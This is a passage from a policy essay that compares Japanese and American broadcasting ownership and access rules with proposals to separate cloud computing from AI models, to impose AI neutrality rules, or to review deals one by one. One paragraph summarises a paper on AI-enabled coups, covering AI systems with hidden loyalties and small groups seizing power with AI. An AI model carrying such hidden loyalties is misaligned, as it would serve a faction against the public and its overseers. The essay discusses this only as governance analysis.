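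The established groups also moved into satellite broadcasting. The Fuji group, for example, has its own channel, BS Fuji. The ministry limits how many transponders, the relay units on a satellite, the companies linked to one holding company may use. This cap on capacity is the closest thing in Japanese broadcasting to a limit on one group's use of compute. In 2024, after a request from Fuji Media Holdings, the ministry consulted on raising the cap, and it loosened the satellite rules that year. All three companies that responded to the consultation belonged to the Fuji group.

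Separation changed terrestrial broadcasting much less. Terrestrial broadcasters kept building, owning and running their own transmitters. A newcomer would have needed a frequency as well as a transmitter, and separation does not create new frequencies.

Terrestrial broadcasters have recently become more interested in sharing transmitters to save money. The relay stations they built for digital television are due for replacement, and a 2023 law lets an NHK subsidiary run such stations for several broadcasters. In December 2025 NHK and the commercial broadcasters agreed in outline that the subsidiary would run about 480 of the smallest relay stations. NHK competes with the commercial broadcasters for viewers, so they will depend on a rival for part of their transmission. An AI developer similarly depends on a rival when it rents computing power from a cloud company that has its own models.

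The duty to supply has not ended disputes over price. When the ministry asked for views on satellite infrastructure in February 2026, broadcasters said that transmission companies should disclose their costs, their plans to reduce them and how they calculate their fees. Customers cannot tell whether a charge is fair just because it has been filed with the ministry. The ministry is now preparing to invite licence applications for a new shared satellite, due for launch in the second half of fiscal 2029.

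## The case for limits on ownership

Japan lets one group own both a satellite transmission company and the channels it carries, and protects the group's rivals with a duty to supply. Supporters of ownership limits would rather stop a company from owning both. Narechania and Sitaraman make this case for AI in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, and Ramzanali (2025) turned a similar idea into a draft American law in *How to Regulate the Cloud*. All three also want neutrality rules, but Narechania and Sitaraman think such rules may be second-best on their own because they are harder to enforce.

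Some campaigners treat concentrated ownership in television and in technology as the same problem. Courtney Radsch, who runs the media centre at the Open Markets Institute, an American anti-monopoly group, responded to the FCC's repeal vote in *CMDG Condemns FCC Decision to Eliminate Checks on Media Consolidation*. Radsch argued that if broadcasters want to compete more fairly with technology companies, the government should break up those companies instead of letting broadcasters grow.

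### Why set the limit in advance

A ban on owning a type of business is fairly easy to enforce because a regulator only has to check whether a company is in that business, without studying its prices or service quality. To enforce a neutrality rule, someone has to monitor how a supplier treats each customer, or customers have to complain about a company they depend on.

Narechania and Sitaraman also doubt that antitrust suits could do the job, because American courts have narrowed the doctrines that a small AI company would need. A company that accuses a cloud provider of selling below cost to drive out rivals has to show that the provider could later recover its losses. The Supreme Court has also rejected a price-squeeze claim, in which a company accuses its supplier of charging rivals a high wholesale price while selling its own product cheaply. Internet providers that bought wholesale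 lines from AT&T brought the claim, and the Court ruled that AT&T had no duty to sell them the lines at all. A model developer that rents computing power from a competitor could lose for the same reason, and it might be afraid to sue its supplier anyway.

If regulators wait until they understand a new technology, its makers may by then be strong enough to block regulation, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, a paper from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, likewise warns that delay could entrench the big technology companies. A milder version of this happened in television in 2004, when Congress set the ownership cap high enough to accommodate two companies that had exceeded the old one.

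Deciding each deal separately can also leave a question unanswered. Opponents of the Nexstar deal argued that cable and satellite subscribers would end up paying for the higher fees they expected from it. The FCC's Media Bureau declined to consider this in March 2026, reasoning that it belonged in a general rulemaking. In August, in a general rulemaking, the commissioners put the question off to reviews of individual deals or to some other rulemaking. Gomez accuses them of shifting responsibility, and cites a pay-TV lobby's count of nine proceedings since February in which the bureau had declined to address the question. The lobby's members pay these fees, so they have an interest, but the FCC did put the question off to the other kind of proceeding both times. A fixed cap avoids the question because it blocks any deal that exceeds it, including one that would lower fees.

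Ownership limits can keep decisions spread among many separate owners, a goal that competition law leaves out. Judge Richard Posner explained the difference in *Schurz Communications v. Federal Communications Commission* (1992), a ruling by the federal appeals court in Chicago. Unlike an antitrust enforcer, the FCC may accept less competition in exchange for more diversity, because Congress told it to serve the public interest. Posner thought the FCC could even shield independent producers from networks that had no market power, at some cost to consumers. An AI regulator would presumably need a similarly broad mandate to do the same.

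### Concentrated power

Narechania and Sitaraman make a version of this argument for AI. If many applications depend on a few models, the owners of those models can influence what people read and discuss, whether to make money or to promote their own beliefs. Large companies also lobby, both on rules for their own industry and on taxes and labour law. These concerns remain even if the models are cheap and good, so a competition case might never address them.

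In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), a paper for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a more extreme danger. They argue that if AI systems surpass top human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, a small group could use them to seize power, even in an established democracy. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects. Such leaders might have an AI workforce loyal only to them, systems with hidden loyalties, or exclusive access to dangerous capabilities.

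Ownership limits would mainly affect exclusive access. Davidson and colleagues discuss two sources of it, concentration between AI projects and concentration within a leading project. A cap on each developer's share might reduce concentration between projects. It would do little about a chief executive with unchecked control of one strong developer, and if there are several strong developers, there may be several such executives.

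In the paper's abstract, Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties and access to frontier systems for several outside parties, but they do not propose an ownership cap. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from multiple independent providers. This gives some support to ownership limits, because governments can follow that advice only while independent providers exist. Two developers that rent from the same cloud company or share a large investor may be less independent than they look.

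### Two designs for AI

A legislature could cap each company's share of one layer, or it could bar a company from owning two adjoining layers. The existing AI proposals take the second form. Nobody appears to have published a proposal for a percentage cap on a layer of AI like the one on television reach. Ramzanali's six recommendations do not include one, and neither do Narechania and Sitaraman's tools. A share cap for AI is therefore an extrapolation from broadcasting.

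Cloud computing shows what such a cap might do. Ramzanali cites estimates that Amazon had 31 per cent of worldwide cloud revenue in the last quarter of 2024, Microsoft 24 per cent and Alphabet, Google's parent, 11 per cent. A 30 per cent cap would have affected only Amazon, by one point. A 20 per cent cap would have made Amazon give up 11 points and Microsoft 4. Alphabet could have nearly doubled its share. Under either cap, all three could have kept their AI models and chatbots.

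A share cap would also need a rule for companies that grow without buying others. A broadcaster's reach changes mainly when it buys or sells a station, and Congress exempted owners who passed 39 per cent through population growth in their markets. A cloud company's share rises whenever customers choose it over its rivals. If the cap counted that kind of growth, a supplier at the limit would have to turn customers away. If it counted only acquisitions, a company could grow to any size by building its own data centres, as much of the industry does.

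Ramzanali's draft law would separate layers instead. It covers any company that rents out basic computing infrastructure or platforms for building software. Twelve months after the law passed, such a company could no longer own a business that develops or sells AI models, AI applications or software delivered as an online service. The ban extends to the owners of cloud companies, so Amazon could not comply by putting its cloud business, AWS, and its AI models in separate subsidiaries. The separated businesses could not share directors or staff. A cloud company could still use AI to improve its own operations, as long as it did not offer that AI to customers.

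Limits on ownership are meant to remove conflicts of interest. The three big cloud companies supply AI developers, invest in them and compete with them. Ramzanali cites findings by the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator, that cloud companies gave partners better prices and that one put a start-up behind a large AI partner in the queue for scarce chips. Narechania and Sitaraman compare separating cloud companies from AI developers to the Hepburn Act of 1906, which stopped railroads from carrying goods made by companies they had a stake in. A cloud company with no model of its own would have less reason to favour one developer over another, although it could still overcharge them all.

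Supporters disagree about which layers of the stack to separate. Narechania and Sitaraman would separate cloud computing from the layers above it but leave chips and cloud together for now, because combining them might bring benefits. The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* goes further down the stack and suggests barring big technology companies from owning data centres and energy companies.

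The draft law applies to cloud companies of any size, because Ramzanali reasons that small businesses play little part in the cloud market and that newcomers should meet the same standards as everyone else. A small cloud company therefore could not launch its own model. Meta could keep both its models and the data centres it builds for its own use, because the draft exempts private clouds. Ramzanali accepts this gap for the sake of a simpler rule. But the exemption might also lead a cloud company that cares most about its models to stop renting to outsiders, which would leave rival developers with less computing power than before.

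The draft treats holding a quarter of a company's stock, profits or board seats as control. That would cover Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, which is roughly 27 per cent according to Tech Policy Press' *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*. A smaller stake would also count if it gave the investor sensitive information or influence over strategy.

### When television separated programmes from networks

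From 1970 to 1995, the FCC imposed a partial separation of this kind on American television. Its financial interest and syndication rules kept the three networks of the time, ABC, CBS and NBC, out of much of the business of owning programmes.

A network paid a producer a fee to show a television series first. If the series lasted for several years, its owner could then sell the reruns to individual stations, which was known as syndication. Stations liked to show five reruns a week, so they wanted only series with many episodes. Most series never lasted that long, and producers relied on the occasional hit to cover their losses on the rest.

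The 1970 rules barred the networks from selling reruns to independent stations. They also barred a network from buying rerun rights or any other financial stake in a series that an outside producer had made. A network could still make and show its own series and then sell the rerun rights to an independent distributor, but it could not keep a share of what the reruns earned.

The FCC feared that the networks would use their control of distribution to take over production. A network might refuse to show a series unless the producer handed over the rerun rights, and then keep the reruns away from the independent stations that competed with its own. A cloud company could do something similar if it rented scarce chips only to developers that gave it a stake.

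By 1980 the FCC's own staff thought the rules were obsolete, and in 1983 the commissioners tentatively decided to phase them out by 1990, but pressure from Congress stopped them. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the FCC then gave Fox a temporary waiver because it was about to supply the 15 hours of prime-time programmes a week that would make it a network under the rules. When a divided FCC rewrote the rules in 1991, Commissioner Quello called them the most heavily lobbied issue in his 17 years at the agency. This history weakens the claim that a fixed limit is hard to lobby around. Companies had no reason to lobby over each programme deal, but they lobbied hard over the rule itself and its exemptions.

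The 1991 version let networks buy rerun rights from outside producers again, but only in separate talks at least 30 days after agreeing the fee for the first showing. It also barred a network from filling more than 40 per cent of its prime-time entertainment schedule with programmes it had made itself, a limit the 1970 rules did not have. This share cap on vertical integration falls between the two designs for AI. An AI equivalent, which nobody seems to have proposed, might let a cloud company use at most 40 per cent of its capacity for its own models.

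### The Schurz ruling

The Seventh Circuit threw out the 1991 rules in 1992, finding that the FCC had ignored the best arguments against them, including some the agency had accepted in 1983. The court did not doubt that the FCC could restrict the networks.

The main argument was that the rules would favour the big Hollywood studios by taking away a way for small producers to reduce their risk. A producer who sells rerun rights to a network gets money early and passes the risk of failure to the network. Small producers need this most, while the big studios could afford to wait. Before 1970 the networks had bought rerun rights more often from small producers than from large ones. Consistent with this argument, by 1992 there were 40 per cent fewer producers of prime-time programmes than two decades earlier, and the share of that programming made by the eight largest had risen from half to 70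 per cent.

Posner also doubted that the rules helped producers bargain. Suppose a network would pay $2 million for the first showing of a series and $1 million for the reruns in a competitive market, but is powerful enough to get each for half price. If the law forbids the producer to sell the network the reruns, the producer still gets only $1 million for the first showing. Another buyer is unlikely to offer more than $500,000 for the reruns, since otherwise the producer would have sold to that buyer even without the rule. The producer is no richer and can no longer share the risk with the network.

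This is a strong reply to the claim that the rules raised producers' incomes, but it does not address the independent stations, which might have had to buy reruns from their competitors. Posner thought a network would rarely withhold reruns it had paid for just to hurt weak stations. He called the risk analysis speculative and allowed that it might be "all wet", because the court needed only to show that the FCC had to respond to it.

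Posner also questioned whether more owners meant more variety. If 90 per cent of viewers want comedy and 10 per cent want ballet, two rival channels will both show comedy, because half of the comedy audience is larger than the whole ballet audience. One owner of both channels would show comedy on one and ballet on the other. AI companies competing for the same mass market might likewise build very similar chatbots. But the example does not address the concern about political power, because the single owner would control both channels.

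In 1993 the FCC dropped most of the old limits immediately instead of defending them again, and it scheduled the rest to expire in November 1995, as the Seventh Circuit recounted in a later ruling. It then moved the expiration date up to September.

### What happened to network ownership after repeal

The FCC's final repeal order, *Network Financial Interest and Syndication Rules* (1995), put the burden of proof on the rules' defenders and accepted only evidence about the market since 1993. It cited NBC's figures on how many hours of prime-time series the three networks made themselves. WGAW, the western branch of the screenwriters' union, later counted the autumn series that came from media conglomerates. The GAO, Congress's audit agency, counted hours from the four major broadcasters and their affiliated studios.

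| Period | What the source counted | Share of prime time |
|---|---|---|
| 1992–93 | Hours made in-house by three networks (NBC's figures, cited by the FCC) | 20.2% |
| 1994–95 | Hours made in-house by three networks (NBC's figures, cited by the FCC) | 25.8% |
| Autumn 1995 | Hours made in-house by three networks (NBC's figures, cited by the FCC) | 22.2% |
| 1989 | Series from media conglomerates (WGAW) | 24% |
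| 1999 | Series from media conglomerates (WGAW) | 72% |
| 2012 | Series from media conglomerates (WGAW) | 92% |
| Four years, 2002–2009 | Hours from major broadcasters and their studios (GAO) | About 76–84% |

These measures do not form a single series, because the results depend heavily on the method of counting. In 1993–94, for example, the networks made about 6 per cent of prime-time series but 19 per cent of the hours. WGAW also has an interest in the argument, because its members write for independent producers as well as for studios, and it supported the old rules. But the GAO, which had no such interest, found the same dominance by companies tied to the broadcasters.

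Part of the change came from mergers between studios and networks. In 1989 most programmes that counted as independent probably came from big Hollywood studios, since the largest eight producers made about 70 per cent of prime time a few years later. In 1995 Disney announced that it would buy ABC. The purchase turned every series that Disney already made for ABC into a network-owned series, although no producer had entered or left the market. But the repeal made such mergers more attractive, because under the old rules a studio that bought one of the three networks would have had to give up much of the rerun business. Fox, which had grown out of a studio, stayed below the threshold at which those rules applied by cutting its schedule to between 12 and 14 hours a week.

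The FCC did not foresee how far independent suppliers would decline. It took their 77.7 per cent share of hours in autumn 1995 as clear proof that networks were not shutting them out. It also played down a fall in the number of suppliers, from 29 in the 1993–94 season to 17 in autumn 1995, noting that the number had dropped before the rules were relaxed. Two years of data were too few to show the effect of mergers that had only just begun. By autumn 2009, studios tied to ABC, CBS, Fox, NBC and Warner Bros. made 82 per cent of the prime-time schedule, according to TV Technology's *Broadcast Nets Own 80 Percent of Prime-time Shows*.

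Critics of the rules can reply that viewers lost little. In a study for the FCC, *Program Diversity and the Program Selection Process on Broadcast Network Television*, Einstein (2002) found that the variety of prime-time programmes had fluctuated but was not significantly different from its 1966 level. The rules began and ended within that period, so neither their introduction nor their end seems to have had a lasting effect on variety.

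Defenders point to the other half of Einstein's findings, that the networks' reasons for choosing programmes changed once they could own them. Hollywood executives had expected this. In the Los Angeles Times' *Networks Can Enter Rerun Market*, Robert Daly, the chairman of Warner Bros., predicted that a network might demand a share of a show's profits in return for airing it. The ownership figures fit that prediction but do not show how the networks got their stakes. The evidence favours the defenders if the limits were meant to keep production in separate hands, but it favours the critics if they were meant to give viewers a wider choice.

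The argument about risk is stronger for AI. Microsoft invested nearly $14 billion in OpenAI and Amazon $8 billion in Anthropic, according to Ramzanali. If his draft law had been in force, both developers would have had to find that money elsewhere. The law would also ban cloud credits, the free computing that providers offer to start-ups. Ramzanali responds that the money comes with conditions, citing the FTC's finding that such partnerships included exclusive rights, some control and commitments to spend on the investor's cloud. The small producers Posner described faced a similar choice between an investor with too much power and no investor.

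How much separation would hurt new developers depends on how large they must be to compete and who else would fund them. It would hurt them least once they could pay for computing out of their own revenue. If the Collingridge argument is right, the cloud companies may by then be too powerful for Congress to separate.

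## The case for access rules instead

Access rules would not restrict who funds AI developers. Microsoft could keep its stake in OpenAI, and Amazon its stake in Anthropic, but a company that sold access to a model would have to treat its customers evenly. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, argue that a model company can build applications without doing harm, but does harm when it uses its control of the model to hold other applications back. Tom Wheeler chaired the FCC when it adopted net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. Ramzanali also wants to separate cloud companies from AI, so access rules and separation can coexist at different layers.

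American broadcasting has tried access rules at least twice, first to protect stations from networks and then to protect new distributors from cable companies.

### The 1941 rules on network contracts

The FCC's *Report on Chain Broadcasting* (1941) described a radio industry so dominated by two networks, NBC and CBS, that most stations wanted to affiliate with one of them. The networks used this position to write one-sided contracts. A station signed up for years, promised to take programmes from no other network and gave the network an option on most of its airtime. It also had to justify refusing a sponsored network programme, and stations ended up accepting almost everything.

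The FCC issued eight rules in May 1941 and softened three of them that October. The rules shortened contracts between networks and stations, ended exclusivity, limited networks' options on stations' airtime, stopped networks from controlling what stations charged advertisers, and protected a station's right to reject programmes. The Supreme Court upheld the rules in 1943, and the FCC later applied them to television.

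Because the FCC licensed stations but not networks, it enforced the rules through the station's licence. The current television rule, which FindLaw reproduces, still begins "No license shall be granted" and applies to stations whose contracts hinder their right to reject programmes. Although the penalty falls on the weaker party, it gives the network a reason to leave the clause out, because the network has no use for a station without a licence. AI applications aren't licensed, so an AI rule would have to bind the model company directly.

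The most visible result came from a rule that worked more like an ownership limit than an access rule. It stopped NBC from running two networks, and NBC sold the smaller one, the Blue Network, to a group that renamed it ABC. The Justice Department filed an antitrust case against NBC and CBS in December 1941 and dropped it once the rules had settled the matter, according to an encyclopedia entry on the *Report on Chain Broadcasting*.

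The right to reject programmes has lasted, but its effect is harder to see. The FCC repealed most of the radio rules in 1977, but the television right to reject survived when the FCC reopened that rule and four others in *Broadcast Services; Network/Affiliate Programming Rules* (1995). Yet the average affiliate used it on only about 1 per cent of prime time in 2001. Affiliates may have had few objections or been afraid to use the right.

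Affiliates petitioned the FCC in 2001 to rule that several clauses in their network contracts were illegal. The dispute ended seven years later. According to the FCC's *Network Affiliated Stations Alliance (NASA) Petition for Inquiry Into Network Practices* (2008), each network had by then negotiated with its affiliates and revised its standard contract, and both sides asked the FCC only to affirm the general principles. The rule gave the affiliates something to bargain with, but most AI start-ups have existed for less than the seven years the dispute took.

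### Making cable programmers sell

Congress went further with cable television in the 1992 Cable Act. Large cable operators owned stakes in many popular channels, and satellite companies needed those channels to win subscribers. The act barred channels with a cable owner from discriminating unfairly between distributors and banned most exclusive deals between those channels and cable operators. Prices could still differ for reasons such as cost or the number of subscribers.

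A distributor that thought a channel had broken these program access rules could complain to the FCC, which could order the channel to sell and even set the price. Satellite television became a serious competitor to cable while the ban on exclusive deals was in force. The rules probably helped, though satellite companies also offered more channels and reached rural homes that cable did not.

The access rules covered only channels that reached distributors by satellite, so Comcast sent its Philadelphia sports channel over land lines and refused to sell it to satellite companies. The FCC did not create a way to file complaints about such channels until 2010. The ban on exclusive deals was due to last ten years. The FCC extended it twice and let it expire in October 2012, but the rules against discrimination remain.

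After two decades, the FCC was still working out what equal treatment meant. Small cable companies buy channels through joint buying groups, and a late-2012 note by the law firm Wiley Rein describes their trade association's request for a standard to compare a group's volume discounts with those of other buyers. Equal treatment is also easier to require of cable channels than of AI models, because supplying one more distributor costs a channel almost nothing, while every request to an AI model uses computing power that could have served someone else.

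### The draft neutrality law

The AI neutrality proposal that Ramzanali and Rajan published in January 2026 includes sample legislation that would apply to anyone who offers a foundation model across state or national borders, and to anyone who owns or controls a company that does. It has no size threshold, so a start-up selling its first model would have the same duties as Google. Its definition of a foundation model covers any AI component that uses statistical or computational techniques to turn inputs into outputs. That would include an ordinary spam filter, so a legislature would need to narrow the definition.

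The main clause borrows from the Communications Act's old rule for telephone companies. A provider may not discriminate unjustly or unreasonably between "similarly situated" customers in price or service. Service includes speed, request limits, reliability and access to model versions, so holding back a new model from some customers could count as discrimination. The provider may still sell faster or more expensive tiers, as long as customers in the same position can buy them on the same terms. The draft doesn't define "similarly situated", although most disputes would probably be about what it means.

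The draft also bans some practices outright:

- bundling a model with a product that customers do not need in order to use it
- favouring owned, partner or investor companies when computing power is short
- charging customers for switching to another model or for using several at once
- using confidential information from a customer's application to compete with it

Providers would have to publish their prices, their reasons for denying service and their policies on who gets priority.

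A provider may still refuse to serve companies that a foreign adversary controls or that are on American sanctions, export-control or national-security lists. Another exception is meant to let providers act against fraud, illegal activity and security threats. As drafted, though, it frees them from any duty to protect against these, when it should let them refuse service because of them. This exception matters a great deal for AI, but the drafting error is easy to fix.

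Ramzanali and Rajan leave open who would enforce the law, suggesting the Federal Trade Commission, the FCC or a new regulator, and possibly lawsuits by states and private companies. They prefer an act of Congress to an agency rule because they expect opponents to challenge a rule in court. The history of net neutrality supports their caution. The FCC adopted it in 2015, repealed it in 2017 and restored it in 2024, and a federal appeals court struck it down in January 2025. In Europe, the Digital Markets Act already bars large platforms from favouring their own products, but Ramzanali and Wheeler note that the European Commission has decided not to extend it to generative AI services.

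### Windsurf

The paper's main example is Windsurf, a coding start-up that lost most of its access to Anthropic's Claude models in June 2025. By that April, Windsurf had annual recurring revenue of about $100 million, and OpenAI was in talks to buy it for about $3 billion. In early May, the press reported that the two companies had agreed on a deal, though neither had announced one.

About a month later, Anthropic told Windsurf that it would cut off nearly all its direct capacity for three Claude models, with less than a week's notice. Windsurf had some capacity through other companies that host Claude, but not enough. It removed free and trial users' access to the models unless they supplied their own Anthropic key, and it cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to offer a substitute. Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), which Windsurf wrote before Cognition bought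 it, complained that Windsurf had always been willing to pay for the capacity. Some frustrated users left for competing tools.

Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan gave two reasons for cutting Windsurf's access to Claude, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", and that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to use its capacity for lasting partnerships.

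Ramzanali and Rajan are more worried about Anthropic's conflict of interest, since it also sold a rival coding agent, Claude Code. In a shorter version of their argument, the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Net Neutrality for AI*, they acknowledge that some people would see the refusal to help OpenAI as normal or even healthy competition.

Later events fit Kaplan's explanation better. The OpenAI deal collapsed, Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and other leaders in a $2.4 billion deal, and in mid-July Cognition, which makes a coding agent called Devin, agreed to buy the rest. Two days after that announcement, Windsurf's paying users had direct access to a Claude model again. Windsurf still competed with Claude Code, as did its new owner. If Anthropic had mainly wanted to weaken rival coding tools, it had as much reason to keep Windsurf cut off in July as in June. The quick return does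 not rule out a mixed motive or help the customers Windsurf lost in the meantime.

The motive would matter less under the draft law. Ramzanali and Rajan conclude that Anthropic could not have cut Windsurf off, charged it more or slowed its service. But on that reading Anthropic might also have to sell Claude to OpenAI itself, which could study Claude's answers and use them to improve its own models. The draft contains no exception for direct rivals. A regulator could decide that a rival developer is not "similarly situated" to an ordinary customer, but Anthropic could then argue the same about a start-up that is about to join a rival. If that argument succeeded, the rule would no longer cover the case that inspired it.

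### Applying the rule

Windsurf's case was easy to notice because Anthropic cut it off completely. Ramzanali and Rajan acknowledge that a provider could instead slow a competitor's service, and economists have modelled when an integrated company gains from doing this. Slowing is harder to detect. A customer can time its own requests, but it cannot tell whether a delay comes from heavy traffic or from a decision to favour someone else, and it cannot see how fast the model answers the provider's own application.

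Published policies would help only if someone could check them against what the provider does. The draft requires no audits or records, although a full bill could add them. A regulator that can compel companies to provide information can uncover such treatment, which is how the FTC learned of the start-up left behind in the queue for chips. Windsurf had no comparable way to test Anthropic's claim about capacity.

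The rule may also fail to cover the provider's own products. Ramzanali and Rajan want it to apply to the provider's own uses of its model, but the draft protects only "customers", including those the provider owns. Claude Code is an Anthropic product and may not legally be a customer. If it isn't, Anthropic could give it a new model months before anyone else without breaking the rule. Clearer drafting could close this gap, but it would also make companies delay their own products until they were ready to serve outsiders.

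Suppose a provider has 100 units of computing power. Its own application needs 60 units, and two outside applications need 40 each, for a total of 140. If the provider serves its own application first, that application gets all 60 units and the outside applications get 20 each. If it cuts every application's share in the same proportion, its own gets about 43 and the others get about 29 each. The draft appears to require something like the second result, since it forbids a provider to favour its own companies when computing power is short.

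The provider could ration by price instead, but a higher price hurts only outsiders, because when the provider's own application pays more, the money stays within the company. A regulator would need separate accounts for the model and the application to see whether the application could afford the price outsiders pay. Access rules would then start to need the kind of supervision that supporters of separation want to avoid. Equal rationing also makes a company share capacity it paid for with its competitors, which could discourage it from building more. Supporters of access rules can reply that a provider expecting growing demand from outsiders still has a good reason to build, because they pay for what they use.

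Safety gives a provider better grounds for refusing service than competition does. In August 2026 OpenAI announced it would stop supplying models to Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX had just bought for $60 billion. SpaceX also owns xAI, which makes the Grok models, so the case looks much like Windsurf's. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI argued that it could not trust SpaceX to follow OpenAI's terms of service. It said that Elon Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had broken those terms, and it said that Twitter had broken its contract after Musk bought the company. It also cited its responsibility for how customers use its next model, Astra, which it would not supply to Cursor at all.

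OpenAI's contract with Cursor let it cancel after a change of owner. When SpaceX acquired Cursor, OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed and proposed to stop supplying its models on 12 November. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* that the European Union's rules on switching cloud providers protect customers who leave a supplier but not those whose supplier cuts them off.

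A neutrality rule would make a regulator decide whether OpenAI's reasons were genuine. OpenAI had other motives, since it competes with xAI and Musk had sued it and lost earlier that year. But the broken terms are a specific reason, and a provider should be able to stop serving a customer it cannot trust to follow its safety rules. The regulator could ask whether OpenAI would have dropped another customer whose owner had behaved the same way. The published refusal policies in the draft would make that comparison easier if enough similar cases exist.

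OpenAI's advice to developers complicates the safety argument. On its help page, OpenAI says they can keep using its models inside Cursor with their own OpenAI accounts, or through a plug-in for Codex, OpenAI's competing coding agent. The models would still work in the same editor, but each developer, instead of SpaceX, would be responsible to OpenAI for how they are used. This may make misuse easier to trace, and it also turns Cursor's users into OpenAI's direct customers.

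An application cut off by one model company may be able to use another's models. Shah and Kalia reported in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor, escalating feud* that within hours Anthropic planned more computing power for Claude in Cursor. Anthropic had itself restricted xAI's use of Claude through Cursor in January. Cursor could still turn to another leading supplier, as Windsurf had turned to Gemini, which weakens the claim that a single model company can destroy an application. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that there are few suppliers to choose from. They cite an estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that three companies received 88 per cent of spending on access to models in 2025. OpenAI had half the market in 2023 and has since lost the lead, but they argue that even a company that leads briefly could do lasting damage to a start-up that depends on the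 best model available.

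## The case for judging each deal on its own

Ownership limits and access rules both require a government to decide in advance what does harm. Supporters of case-by-case review doubt that anyone can do so reliably while an industry is changing fast. They would rather have a regulator or court examine each merger or partnership as it comes up and block the harmful ones. The FCC took this position on television in 2026, and some competition lawyers take it on AI.

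### What a single number misses

The American cap measured national reach, which the FCC considers a poor guide to a station group's bargaining power, finances or service to the public. Reach does not measure actual viewing. The broadcasters' lobby told the FCC that even during prime time in 2024, fewer than one American in ten was watching a broadcast station at any given minute.

Suppose one company owns unpopular VHF stations in markets with 40 per cent of households, and another owns the most popular VHF stations in markets with 38 per cent. The second company has more influence over viewers, but only the first breaks the cap.

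The FCC also points out, correctly, that a deal below the cap can be harmful. But the agency already reviewed those deals one by one, so the cap never obliged it to approve a bad one. The cap did harm mainly by stopping good deals. Nobody can say how much harm it did, because companies seldom propose deals that a rule forbids.

Carr (2026), in *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*, used newspapers to show the danger of keeping an old rule. In the 1970s the FCC barred companies from owning a daily newspaper and a broadcast station in the same area, and it kept the ban until Trump's first term. Nearly 3,500 newspapers have closed, and Carr thinks the ban contributed by keeping investment out. But the ban excluded only local broadcasters, and many newspapers closed even though other buyers were available. Gomez notes that the largest newspaper chains grew from a third of the industry to 70 per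 cent over roughly the period when the country lost more than 3,300 papers. The example is better evidence that the FCC can keep a rule for decades after its reasons have weakened than that the ban contributed to the closures.

The FCC's experience with mobile phone companies suggests a compromise. The agency once capped how much of the airwaves a mobile company could hold in an area. In 2001 it decided to abolish that cap, and it has since judged deals individually using a "spectrum screen", a threshold that flags deals for closer study without forbidding them. An AI regulator could set a similar threshold based on share of cloud capacity. Companies would know which deals would attract attention, and the regulator could still approve a large deal that helped customers.

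### When a network can go around its affiliates

The FCC's other main argument is that streaming has weakened the 2003 case for the cap, which assumed that a network needed affiliates wherever it owned no station. By the end of 2025, Disney+ had an estimated 53.6 million American subscribers, Paramount+ 44.9 million and Peacock 44.3 million. A network can now reach those people without any station, so buying more stations would add less to its power. According to the FCC's account of its comments, even Free Press, which opposes the repeal, accepts that the old argument about the balance of power no longer works. Free Press still wants a cap because it thinks the largest station groups now want to spread the same programmes as widely as the networks do, at the expense of local ones.

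Streaming is only a partial substitute for local stations so far. About 121 million American households have internet service, and each network's streaming service reaches well under half of them. The FCC says that affiliates remain an important way of distributing network programmes, and it expects larger station groups to bargain harder because of that. Its argument holds only if stations matter enough to give Nexstar leverage, but not enough to make a network want many more of them. Both could be true for a while, but if streaming keeps growing, the larger groups will lose the leverage the FCC hopes to give them.

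A limit on one route generally works only while there is no good alternative, and it also matters who gains the alternative. Streaming gave networks a second way to reach viewers without giving affiliates a second source of network programmes. This weakened the affiliates, so the cap stopped working while the problem it was meant to address got worse. That is a reason to replace the cap with something that covers streaming, or to enforce the rules on network contracts more strictly, which the FCC says it could do. If affiliates had gained other sources of popular programmes, they would have needed less protection of any kind.

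The layers of AI differ in this respect:

- **Applications.** A developer can reach users through its own chatbot, through its API or inside another company's software. A limit on how many applications it owns would therefore be easy to get around, much as networks got around the station cap.
- **Models.** Application makers have alternatives here. Windsurf offered its users Gemini when it lost most of its access to Claude, and a company can run a downloadable model on servers it rents or owns.
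- **Cloud computing.** The richest developers can arrange their own data centres, as OpenAI is doing with the Japanese investor SoftBank in a $500 billion project called Stargate. A start-up cannot, but it can rent from smaller suppliers such as CoreWeave.
- **Chips.** Nvidia leads, and its customers have fewer places to go. AMD sells competing chips, and Google and Amazon design their own, but a developer that switches to Google's chips depends on a company with rival models.

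A limit would therefore have most force over chips and cloud computing, and it would help small developers more than large ones.

### The division of labour in AI

*A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (Barnett, 2026) makes the fullest case against acting early on AI. Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, compares today's regulators to the police in the film *Minority Report*, who arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed.

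Regulators worry that a cloud company could use its strength in computing to take over the market for models. Chicago school economists, who were sceptical of many antitrust suits, long ago questioned that kind of claim with an argument similar to Posner's about television reruns. Suppose users will pay $20 a month for a chatbot, and a developer spends $8 a month per user on everything except computing. A cloud company with no competitors could charge the developer $12 for computing and take all the profit. If it ran an equally good chatbot itself at the same cost, it would also make $12. It gains nothing by driving the developer out, so if it buys the developer, it is probably trying to save money or improve the product.

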